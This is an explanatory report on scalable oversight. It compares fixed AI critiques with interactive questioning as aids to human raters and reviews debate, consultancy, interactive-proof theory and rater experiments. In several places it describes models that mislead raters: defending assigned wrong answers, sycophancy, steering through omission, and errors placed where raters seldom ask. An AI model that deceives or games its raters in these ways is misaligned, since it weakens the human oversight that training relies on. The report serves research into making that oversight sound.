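# Questioning an AI assistant or reading its critique: how each affects the accuracy of human raters

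## The two ways of helping a rater

A *rater* is a person who judges how good or correct an AI system's *output* is. An output may be an answer, a summary, a piece of code or other work. Developers depend on these ratings to train AI systems. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second program to predict the raters' scores, then adjust the AI system until its outputs score well with that program. Developers also use ratings to test a finished system, for example to measure how often its answers are false.

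Raters' errors therefore pass into the systems they rate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that unreliable feedback may reward behaviour that only looks good, including misleading claims and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with what its user seems to believe. Raters make errors even on small tasks. The team, at Google DeepMind, asked 475 people to decide whether single sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. Participants could search the web, but their ratings matched the reference labels only 75.1% of the time.

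Many outputs are much harder to check than a sentence. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons: the work may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a company's computer network, or its effects may appear only later, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. Length alone can also make an output hard to check, since a rater would have to read the whole of a novel written by a model to judge it.

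*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not reliably judge alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making good use of limited human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Methods that make up for a rater's lack of skill can worsen a shortage of time, and vice versa. For example, a long conversation might make a rater more accurate but take half an hour. (Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" for the problem of skill, to distinguish it from the problem of volume.) *Comprehension Audits* also reports no documented case of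 a leading AI company using such methods in production, so the evidence is limited to theory and experiments.

In recursive reward modeling, an early proposal from Leike and colleagues, developers train a model on human feedback, use it to help people evaluate the outputs of a more capable model, and repeat the process. To help someone evaluate a novel, the helper model might summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing the book.

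The model that helps the rater, called the *assistant*, can do so in two ways. In a *fixed critique*, the assistant describes the output's flaws in a single text written beforehand, and the rater cannot reply. In *interactive questioning*, the rater chooses what to ask and can follow up on the assistant's replies. Bowman and colleagues count model-written critique and plain conversation among candidate techniques for scalable oversight.

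### An invented example

In this made-up example, a model has summarised a 40-page contract between a shop and a software supplier in ten sentences. Nine are correct. According to the tenth, the shop can leave the contract at any time on 30 days' notice. Clause 14 does give a right to leave on 30 days' notice, but clause 3, many pages earlier, sets a minimum term of two years. Two raters, Ana and Ben, must decide whether the summary is accurate. Neither is a lawyer. Both can open the contract, but neither has time to read all of it.

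Ana receives a fixed critique with three points: the summary leaves out the cap on the supplier's liability, its sentence on data storage is vague, and its sentence on leaving the contract omits the minimum term in clause 3. She compares clause 3 with the summary and marks the summary as wrong. This takes her a few minutes because the assistant has already told her where to look.

But if the critique had contained only the first two points, Ana would have had no reason from it to check clause 3, and she might well have taken the short list as a sign that the rest was sound. A critique can also contain a false criticism. Ana could check it against the contract, but she could not ask the assistant what it was based on.

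Ben can question the assistant in a chat window but has no critique to read. He asks which clause supports the sentence about leaving, and the assistant quotes clause 14, which seems to confirm the sentence. He then asks whether any other clause limits this right, and the assistant quotes the minimum term. The chat let Ben base his second question on the first answer, which a text written in advance does not allow.

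But Ben had to do more of the work. He had to think to ask about the right to leave, when he might have asked about price and delivery instead, and he had to keep asking after he got a quotation that was genuine but incomplete. If he had stopped there, he would have been more confident in a false sentence than when he began. His wording also mattered, because a sycophantic model might have agreed if he had asked it to confirm that the shop can leave whenever it likes.

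The assistant can move either rater's verdict by what it says, omits or emphasises, whether or not anyone intends it. This is called *steering*. A critique steers Ana through its choice of points, and an answer that ends with clause 14 steers Ben. *Over-reliance* is when either rater accepts the assistant's advice when it is wrong.

Ben's first question was a request for information. His second was closer to *cross-examination*, questioning meant to expose a contradiction or an unsupported claim. Even when a study lets people ask questions, they may do very little cross-examination.

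### What else differs between studies

The experiments differ in more than whether raters can question the assistant, and it is easy to mistake the effects of those other differences for the effect of questioning.

The main difference between Ana's case and Ben's is who chooses the points to examine, but the two can overlap. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a model's answers can influence which questions come next, so the person asking does not fully control which points are examined. One experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches: the model chose the points by listing questions worth looking into, and the participants did the research themselves on the web.

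It also matters whether the assistant wrote the output. A model that missed clause 3 when it summarised the contract may miss it again when Ben asks, while a separate model might miss different things. In that web-research experiment, the assistant was the same model whose answers the participants were checking.

Raters also differ in whether they can see the source. Ana and Ben could open the contract. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the rater, called a "judge" in this line of research, saw only excerpts of the story that the questions were about. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks of this sort, along with others in which judge and expert had the same information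 and differed only in ability. A judge who cannot see the source depends on the expert for the facts, so a benefit from questioning the expert may shrink once the judge can look things up.

The number of rounds also varies. Khan and colleagues fixed it at three, while Michael and colleagues let judges stop when they liked and deducted a little from the judges' scores for each extra round. Questioning an assistant for a single round is similar to requesting a critique from it.

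Finally, some designs let the rater restart the conversation. Bowman and colleagues gave their participants a button that removed the earlier exchange from the model's input but kept it on their screens. A restart makes cross-examination stronger because the assistant can't fit its new answer to its old one, and the rater can compare the two.

### Sandwiching, consultancy and debate

To test these methods, researchers must know the right answer and the rater must not. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than the participants but less than a group of experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking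 a clinician or consulting the medical literature. Bowman and colleagues, who ran an early test of the idea, replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. This makes the experiment much cheaper but leaves out the long, open-ended outputs for which raters most need help.

In a sandwiching experiment, the model may try to help the rater reach the right verdict, or researchers may instruct it to defend an answer whether or not that answer is true. They give this instruction to imitate a model that misleads people without being told to.

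In *consultancy*, which Michael and colleagues introduced, an expert argues for one answer and a judge questions the expert before deciding. The researchers assign the expert the right or wrong answer at random, so the expert argues for the wrong one half the time. They chose this even split to make consultancy comparable to debate, where one of two answers is always wrong, and to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell a true output from one that only sounds true.

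In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it prefers, so a capable model usually argues for the right one. The term comes from a 2024 proposal by Roger, in which developers also train the model to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues use the term for a version without this training, and they describe Bowman and colleagues' chat experiment as close to open consultancy.

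In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two experts argue for opposite answers before a judge. Advocates hope that a lie will be harder to defend than to refute when the debaters are equally able. The judge reads the exchange and, in interactive versions, can also question the debaters.

Of these set-ups, debate is the least like Ben's situation. Zhang and colleagues note that a user who reviews one model's answer and questions the model about it is in effect a judge in a consultancy. If Ben's assistant wrote the summary and believes it is correct, he is in an open consultancy, in which nobody has told the assistant to mislead him, though it still may.

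### The deference baseline

Studies of help for raters report speed and confidence as well as accuracy, and the three don't always improve together. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new interface for checking the recorded steps of AI agents. People found errors faster with it and felt surer of their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Extra confidence without extra accuracy worsens *calibration*, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, if raters were already too sure, but can improve it if they were too hesitant.

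A gain in accuracy can be measured against the same people working unaided. A stricter comparison is with the *deference baseline*, the accuracy a rater would reach by always accepting the model's own answer. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, an AI rater working alone was right 87.7% of the time, against 75.1% for unaided people. Help that raised those people's accuracy to 85% would be a large improvement, but the developer would still get more accurate ratings from the AI alone.

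People can become more accurate after talking to an AI assistant and still be less accurate than the assistant alone. In *Confirmation bias*, the longer version of the paper with the web-research experiment, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer two-option questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while the model alone scored 75%. A report of only the first two figures would have made the conversation look like a success. Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers beforehand; those who had only the conversation reached 69%. The exact figures are no guide to current assistants, because the researchers chose the questions so that the model would score 75%, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

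A little arithmetic shows why the baseline is hard to beat. Take questions with two options and a model that is right with probability $m$. Let $c$ be the share of its wrong answers that the rater rejects, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the rater wrongly rejects. The rater's accuracy is

$$m(1-f) + (1-m)c,$$

which exceeds $m$ only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

The more accurate a model is, the better a rater must be at telling its wrong answers from its right ones to improve on it. If the model is right 75% of the time, the rater must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the rate must be more than nineteen times as high.

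Experiments on human-AI teams in general have had similar results. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 such experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which teams did worse on average than the better of the two partners alone. When the AI outperformed the people, the team typically did worse than the AI alone. The overall shortfall did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken separately. Many of the tasks also had little to do with rating AI outputs, so the meta-analysis is evidence only by analogy.

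Beating the baseline does not prove that the rater checked anything, either. A rater might know the answer to one question in five and accept the model's answer to the rest without examining any arguments. If the model is right on 75% of both groups, the rater scores 80%, higher than the model's 75%. Recchia and colleagues warn that this strategy stops providing meaningful oversight as models become more capable, because there are fewer questions that the rater can answer and the model can't.

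Consultancy with assigned sides avoids part of the problem. A judge who always accepts the expert's answer is right exactly half the time, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from telling good arguments from bad, or from what the judge already knew. But this setup is less realistic, because raters usually work with models they know are right far more than half the time. For this reason Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as the standard comparison. They knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

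## What theory says questioning can add

Computer scientists have studied a closely related choice since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined the *interactive proof*. In their model, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier*, who has very little, that a statement is true. The verifier has no reason to trust the prover. A rater is in a similar position when judging a capable assistant's work that the rater could not do alone. Mathematicians have worked out exactly what the verifier in this model gains by asking questions instead of reading a finished proof.

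### Reading a proof and questioning the prover

The class NP contains the problems in which every true statement has a short written proof that a verifier can check quickly by reading it, without asking questions. For example, the statement might be that some setting of $n$ true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. To prove it, the prover writes the setting down and the verifier plugs it in. Proving that *no* setting works is much harder, because there are $2^n$ settings to rule out. Most computer scientists believe that such statements have no short written proof in general.

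A verifier who can ask questions and toss coins can check that harder kind of statement too. A problem is in the class IP if some method of questioning lets an honest prover get any true statement accepted with probability at least 2/3, while no prover can get a false one accepted with probability above 1/3. Repeating the questioning makes both error probabilities as small as the verifier likes. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time.

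*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) gives an example. Marla says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi, and Arthur wants proof. She turns her back, he tosses a coin to decide which drink goes in which cup, and she tastes both and names them. Someone who could not taste the difference would be right half the time, and would get 50 rounds in a row right about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. Marla's success over many rounds convinces Arthur that she can taste a difference he may be unable to taste himself, which nothing she could have written down beforehand would have done.

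The method behind Shamir's theorem, called *sumcheck*, shows what follow-up questions can achieve. Suppose the prover claims that no setting makes the formula true. The verifier turns the formula into a polynomial $g(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ that equals 1 at every setting that makes the formula true and 0 at every other setting. The claim is now that the values of $g$ over all $2^n$ settings add up to $K=0$, and both sides do their arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$. The questioning then goes as follows:

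1. The verifier asks for the sum with the first variable left open. This is a polynomial in one variable, and the prover sends some polynomial $s(X_1)$.
2. The verifier checks that $s(0)+s(1)=K$ and rejects if it does not.
3. The verifier draws a random number $a$ and asks the prover to justify the value $s(a)$. This is a claim of the same kind as the original, with one variable fewer.

If $K$ is wrong, the prover can pass step 2 only by sending a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so the random $a$ almost always leaves the prover with another false claim. After $n$ rounds no open variables remain, and the verifier can check the last claim by computing the value alone. The verifier catches a false claim with probability at least $(1-d/p)^n$, which is very close to 1 when $p$ is large enough.

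All this is a gain only if PSPACE is larger than NP, as computer scientists believe. A related question is whether P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) reports that this question was still open in late November. If P equals NP, the verifier could settle both statements about the formula without a prover.

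### Why the questions must be unpredictable

Questions by themselves don't expand what a verifier can check. Arora and Barak prove that a verifier who tosses no coins can check exactly the problems in NP, even after many rounds of questioning. Without coins, each question follows from the statement and the earlier replies, so the prover can work out the whole conversation in advance and write it down as a fixed proof. The verifier then reads the transcript and confirms that the questions are the ones it would have asked and that the conversation ends in acceptance.

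Something similar applies to raters. Suppose everyone who checks a contract summary asks which clause supports each sentence and whether another clause limits it. The assistant could answer those questions in a written critique. A dialogue would still save reading, since each rater would see only the answers they wanted, but it would produce no more evidence than a text could. And if a model has learned which questions raters usually ask, its remaining errors may be in the places raters seldom ask about.

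Arthur has to hide his coin toss from Marla, but interactive proofs in general don't require lasting secrecy. With two extra rounds, the verifier can use a different method that reveals every toss as soon as it happens. This works as long as the prover can't predict the next toss when answering the latest question.

Randomness also helps without any dialogue. According to the PCP theorem, every true statement in an NP problem has a fixed proof, in a special format, that a verifier can check by reading a small constant number of randomly chosen symbols. Part of the apparent benefit of questioning therefore comes from random spot checks, which a rater can also do on a document. For much harder problems, the fixed proof becomes a table of the prover's answers to every possible question. The table is too long to write out, but a live prover can supply any entry on request.

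A live prover, unlike a table, can also fit its answer to what the verifier has already asked. The verifier can counter this by questioning two provers who cannot communicate, as police question suspects in separate rooms. If both get the same question and their answers differ, at least one of them isn't keeping to an agreed set of answers. With two provers, the verifier can check every problem in the class NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

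### What carries over to people

Raters can readily use random checking when they can list the parts of an output and compare any one of them with a source. They can also use separate questioning, since they can restart the conversation and repeat a question, as the participants in Bowman and colleagues' study could.

The theorems' guarantees depend on conditions that often don't hold for human raters. The verifier in the theorems never misreads a reply or gets tired, and its questions have a known chance of exposing any false statement. Ben, in the contract example, had no idea how likely his questions were to expose an error. People also seldom choose their questions at random, and many outputs that raters judge, such as essays or advice, are not simply true or false.

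Arora and Barak point out that in many known interactive proofs, an honest prover has to do harder computations than those needed to decide whether the statement is true. An assistant may likewise produce a correct output but fail to answer fair questions about it, in which case a strict questioner would reject the output.

### A protocol for a fallible verifier

Zhang and colleagues include both kinds of failure in the theory. In their protocol, a person decides whether to accept one fixed claim by a model. Their running example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. Before the dialogue starts, the organiser writes a complete list of requirements: each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and sessions that share a speaker or a room must not overlap.

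The model gives an opening argument. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant records, and compares them with the originals. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails whatever the model replies. One failure ends the review with a rejection. The review also ends in rejection if the organiser runs out of rounds before collecting enough evidence. The organiser may ask for explanations, but these use up rounds and add no evidence. If the model changes the schedule, a new review begins.

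To measure the evidence, let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly. With one random draw from $J$ requirements, $q = 1 - 1/J$. Let $c$ be the lowest chance that the organiser does carry it out correctly, whatever the model has replied. A false claim then passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q),$$

which allows for the worst case, in which every bungled check counts as a pass. An evidence score starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$, and a failed check sets it to zero. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk of accepting a false claim that they are willing to run. For a risk of 5%, the score must reach 20.

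Zhang and colleagues' first theorem is that the probability of *ever* accepting a false claim is at most $\delta$, whatever strategy the model uses, honest or not. When the claim is false, the score grows by a factor of $1/\bar q$ with probability at most $\bar q$ and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it does not grow. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20.

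Their second theorem concerns true claims. Let $a$ be the lowest chance that an honest model answers a question adequately. If the organiser needs $K$ passed checks, they accept a true claim with probability at least

$$\prod_{m=1}^{K} a_m c_m.$$

Each extra check lowers the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim. If the model and the organiser each succeed 99% of the time, that chance falls to 82% with ten checks.

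Errors and fatigue therefore limit how long a review should be. In one of the paper's examples, a false claim passes a correct check at most 20% of the time, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by a tenth of a percentage point each round. The reviewer wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. A review of two to eleven checks meets both targets. One check gives too little evidence, and with twelve the reviewer may reject too many true claims.

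#### Several small checks or one large one

A single check of the whole claim may be exact in principle, but a person who bungles it 6% of the time may accept a false claim 6% of the time. With several small checks, the chances that a false claim passes multiply, so the product can be much smaller than any of them. But splitting a fixed amount of effort gives each check less of it, and a true claim has to survive every one. Zhang and colleagues model the reviewer's reliability on check $i$ as

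$$c_i = f(e_i,\xi)\,e^{-\ell_i/r(\xi)},$$

where $e_i$ is the effort spent, $\xi$ is the reviewer's expertise, and $\ell_i$ is the mental load, meaning how much the reviewer has to read and keep in mind. The function $f$ never falls as effort or expertise rises, and $r$ never falls as expertise rises. Small checks win only if each one's load is far enough below the load of the large check to make up for both costs. An expert can carry more at once, so expertise can remove the advantage.

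Their numerical example is a claim that one 20-by-20 matrix is the product of two others. The large check is to multiply the two matrices in full. The small check, which Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time. The targets are to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time.

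| Review | Accepts a wrong product, at most | Accepts a right product, at least | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| One full multiplication, with half the assumed load | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |

Four small checks would be too few, and six would be too many. The last row shows that the comparison depends on the mental loads, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

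#### Follow-up questions

The first theorem's bound depends on the organiser drawing requirements at random, but people naturally question a model by following up on its replies. If the organiser asks about whatever the model has just mentioned, the model could keep the conversation on sound parts of the schedule, and a long run of passes would then be very weak evidence that the rest is sound. A follow-up that exposes a conflict is still conclusive grounds for rejecting the schedule.

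Zhang and colleagues' solution is to mix the two kinds of question. In each round, the organiser either follows up or, with a probability fixed beforehand, draws a requirement at random. The model sees the question but not how the organiser chose it. Each pass then counts as evidence only as far as the share of questions drawn at random justifies.

This requires many checks. For a schedule with 100 requirements, an organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly and accepts a 5% risk needs 332 passed checks if every question is random, and 1,663 if only one question in five is. The example allows 20 rounds. Checking all 100 requirements once would take far less work, and would give a certain answer if the organiser made no mistakes.

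#### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues simulated the protocol with language models and did not test it on human raters. One model defended an answer and a second questioned it, without the random checks or the evidence score. In a test on 198 science questions from the benchmark GPQA Diamond, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 defended and the smaller Haiku 4.5 questioned. Answers that Haiku accepted without any revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% of cases. This rose to 9% when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and told it to keep up a convincing defence.

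The same pair did badly on 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. The paper suggests this may be because the questioner could not check the difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood. Human raters may well do the same when they judge answers outside their own field.

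The theorems also do not show whether a dialogue is better than a fixed text. They compare small checks with one large check, and a rater can make small random checks of a fixed document too. To find out what the dialogue adds, Zhang and colleagues propose a study with three groups. One group reviews the whole claim at once, one works through small pieces of evidence in a fixed, indexed document, and one requests the same pieces from a model.

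### What random checks find and what they miss

A calculation made for this report, not taken from Zhang and colleagues, shows how much the number of checks needed to find a flaw depends on how many flaws there are. A schedule has 2,000 requirements. A reviewer checks them at random against the records and rejects the schedule at the first failure.

Suppose a false schedule breaks 5% of its requirements, which is 100 of them. It passes 59 random checks with probability

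$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048,$$

so 59 checks are just enough to bring the risk of accepting it below 5%. The length of the schedule makes no difference here. A schedule with 200,000 requirements, 5% of them broken, would also need 59 checks.

Now suppose the reviewer wrongly fails 1% of sound items. A perfect schedule passes all 59 checks with probability $0.99^{59} \approx 0.55$, so the reviewer rejects almost half of all perfect schedules. If the reviewer checked every failed item again, and the second check were independent of the first, they would accept a perfect schedule about 99% of the time. But a reviewer who has misunderstood a rule will probably make the same mistake twice.

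If the schedule breaks only one requirement, 59 checks find it with probability

$$1-\left(\frac{1999}{2000}\right)^{59} \approx 0.03.$$

If one of 2,000 requirements is broken, a reviewer who checks them at random without repeats needs 1,900 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. A critique that names the broken requirement reduces this to one check.

A critique can prove that an output is flawed even if the rater doesn't trust the assistant, because the rater can check the flaw directly, just as they could check the written setting that makes a formula true. But a critique that reports no flaws doesn't prove that the output is correct. It would read the same if the output had no flaws, if the assistant missed one, or if the assistant found one and left it out. Such a critique is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the rater knows how often the assistant reports flaws that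 exist. Even without that knowledge, fifty-nine passed checks support the modest conclusion that the schedule probably breaks fewer than 5% of its requirements.

### Cross-examination between debaters

Random checks need a list of items to draw from, which an argument in ordinary language rarely includes. A dishonest arguer can also change what the words mean. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a rule against this in 2020, after practice debates at OpenAI. In each debate, two people who had studied a physics problem argued before a judge who found it confusing, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. One problem asked what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

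Free-form debates fell short of this. The dishonest debater could claim not to understand a question, call it ambiguous, or reply with a new question. The team then had debaters break their arguments into short claims and argue about one claim at a time. Ambiguity then became the main problem.

In a toy example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater says that three are "between 0 and 5" and two are "between 5 and 10", and can defend the first claim by listing 2, 3 and 5, or the second by listing 5 and 7. Each defence sounds reasonable, but together they count 5 twice. The honest debater can challenge only one of the claims, and the dishonest debater can wait until then to decide whether "between" includes the endpoints.

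Under the *cross-examination* rule, a debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which has not seen what came later. The honest debater asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it says no, the honest debater attacks the second claim, because only 7 is left. If it says yes, the weakness must be in the first claim or in adding the counts. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge. In the formal theory, this rule extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class that a verifier reaches with two separate provers.

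Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team tried to imitate the effect, for example by returning to an earlier point in the debate and replaying it in good faith. Barnes and Christiano thought the rule helped in several practical examples but reported no accuracy figures. They also described a tactic the rule might not stop, in which a dishonest debater presents an argument so long or confusing that neither side knows which step is wrong, leaving the honest debater unsure where to attack.

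In this design a debater, not the rater, asks the questions. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the answers a debater chooses to quote. The debater who asks is supposed to know everything the opponent knows, and so can tell which word needs clarifying. A rater usually can't, and restarting the conversation doesn't help a rater who hasn't thought of the right question. In consultancy, where the judge asks the questions, judges have generally been less accurate than in debate.

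### Verdicts on single steps

Zhang and colleagues' small checks and the OpenAI team's debates about single claims both rely on people judging a small piece of a problem correctly. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can do this, using *factored evaluation*, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument. The judges could not ask questions, so the results apply to questioning only by analogy.

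Experts read reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them that were almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They supported each claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who had not read the review estimated how likely a single step was to hold. An argument passed only if all its steps passed, the same rule that Zhang and colleagues use. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

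Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges saw the full arguments, the most favourable method of combining their estimates accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69% of the verdicts were correct. But Ought chose that method after seeing the data. Another reasonable method, which took the median estimate for each step and required it to exceed 75%, got only 55% correct. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing even false claims. The full arguments also did not clearly do better than simpler ones that had quotations but no subclaims.

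Under one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotation from a review, which called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents", is genuine and seems to fit, but elsewhere the review mentions that one of them has graduated from college. Ben made the same kind of mistake with clause 14.

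It is hard to see how to set Zhang and colleagues' bounds for steps like these. An organiser can compare two times in a schedule without knowing anything else about the conference, but the meaning of a quotation can depend on the whole review. A judge allowed to ask questions could have found out how old the activists were, but would first have had to notice that the quotations did not settle it.

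## Experiments in which raters received fixed help

A critique can mention a missing fact that raters, like Ought's judges, would not have thought to look for. Two teams at OpenAI measured how many more flaws people report when they read a model's critiques.

### Finding flaws in summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer text, such as the measures a city had taken against the coronavirus. Participants wrote down as many flaws as they could find. In half of the conditions, they also saw up to eight critiques by the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

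To check that people were catching real errors, the researchers had some of the summary writers plant a subtle flaw. Participants found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. The writers then judged whether each reported flaw was genuine. With critiques, the number of genuine flaws reported per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, while the share of reported flaws that were genuine barely changed (73% without critiques, 71% with them). False alarms therefore rose too, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary, as calculated from these figures.

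Reporting the extra flaws took little additional time. In an earlier trial, people reported 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in every case. But most of the flaws that people reported with help came directly from the model's critiques, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. Their average rating of model-written summaries also fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of that drop was probably justified, but the model produced critiques even of flawless summaries, so the lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate.

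Saunders and colleagues did not score the model's critiques without a person involved, so their experiment can't show what the person added. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) made that comparison for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to write critiques and tested it alongside contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python.

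In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT identified this security hole. It also flagged the program's inability to write to files as a possible vulnerability, although nobody had asked for that feature.

Some of the test programs contained bugs that the researchers had paid contractors to insert. CriticGPT caught many more of these than other contractors did, although the contractors could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular code libraries.

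Other test programs contained bugs that contractors had already noticed in ordinary rating work. For these programs, McAleese and colleagues compared reviews by contractors alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by contractors who received CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. The contractors who had a draft missed fewer serious problems than those without one, but no fewer than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided contractors.

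The contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each review, preferred the edited reviews to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's own reviews to those of unaided contractors 63% of the time.

A critic can catch more bugs by making more claims, but then more of its claims are false. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by selecting longer or shorter critiques. They did not know which balance would give the most accurate ratings, because they would have had to collect separate ratings for each one.

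They also ran the critic on answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap overstates the benefit of reading a critique, since the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. False critiques may also have convinced some of the second raters who agreed.

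### From flaws to verdicts

Many raters have to decide which of two outputs is better, and listing more flaws doesn't necessarily help them decide. Saunders and colleagues originally wanted to test whether critiques help with such decisions, using the combined judgment of five unaided people as the right answer. Human-written critiques made individual raters more accurate, but model-written critiques brought only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The team then moved on to counting flaws.

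McAleese and colleagues used a firmer standard of correctness, the official tests for difficult programming-contest problems. They paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed, and contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. A model-written critique of each solution did not help them significantly. The researchers had drawn a great many samples from ChatGPT to find wrong solutions that could fool a contractor. The critic, an early version, got one attempt per solution and could not spot the bugs. The researchers suspected that this difference in computing effort explained the failure.

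Both critics are now several generations old, and current models would surely catch more of those bugs. But the mismatch may persist in training, which also searches through many outputs and keeps those that raters like. The remaining errors are likely to be ones that both the rater and the critic miss.

### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

A critic that misses a bug leaves the rater no worse informed, but one that makes a convincing false claim can turn a right verdict into a wrong one. The most detailed evidence on this comes from experiments in which an AI gives a verdict with a fixed explanation. These experiments apply to critiques by analogy, because the explanation defends the AI's verdict and may say that nothing is wrong. In both cases, though, the person has to decide whether to accept an argument that they can read but not question.

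Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool one another. The workers were in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and the others also saw Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, both, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing for opposite verdicts. People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw passages and 74% for those who also saw an explanation. People took one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with passages.

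The averages hide a large difference between the claims ChatGPT judged correctly and the ones it got wrong:

| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

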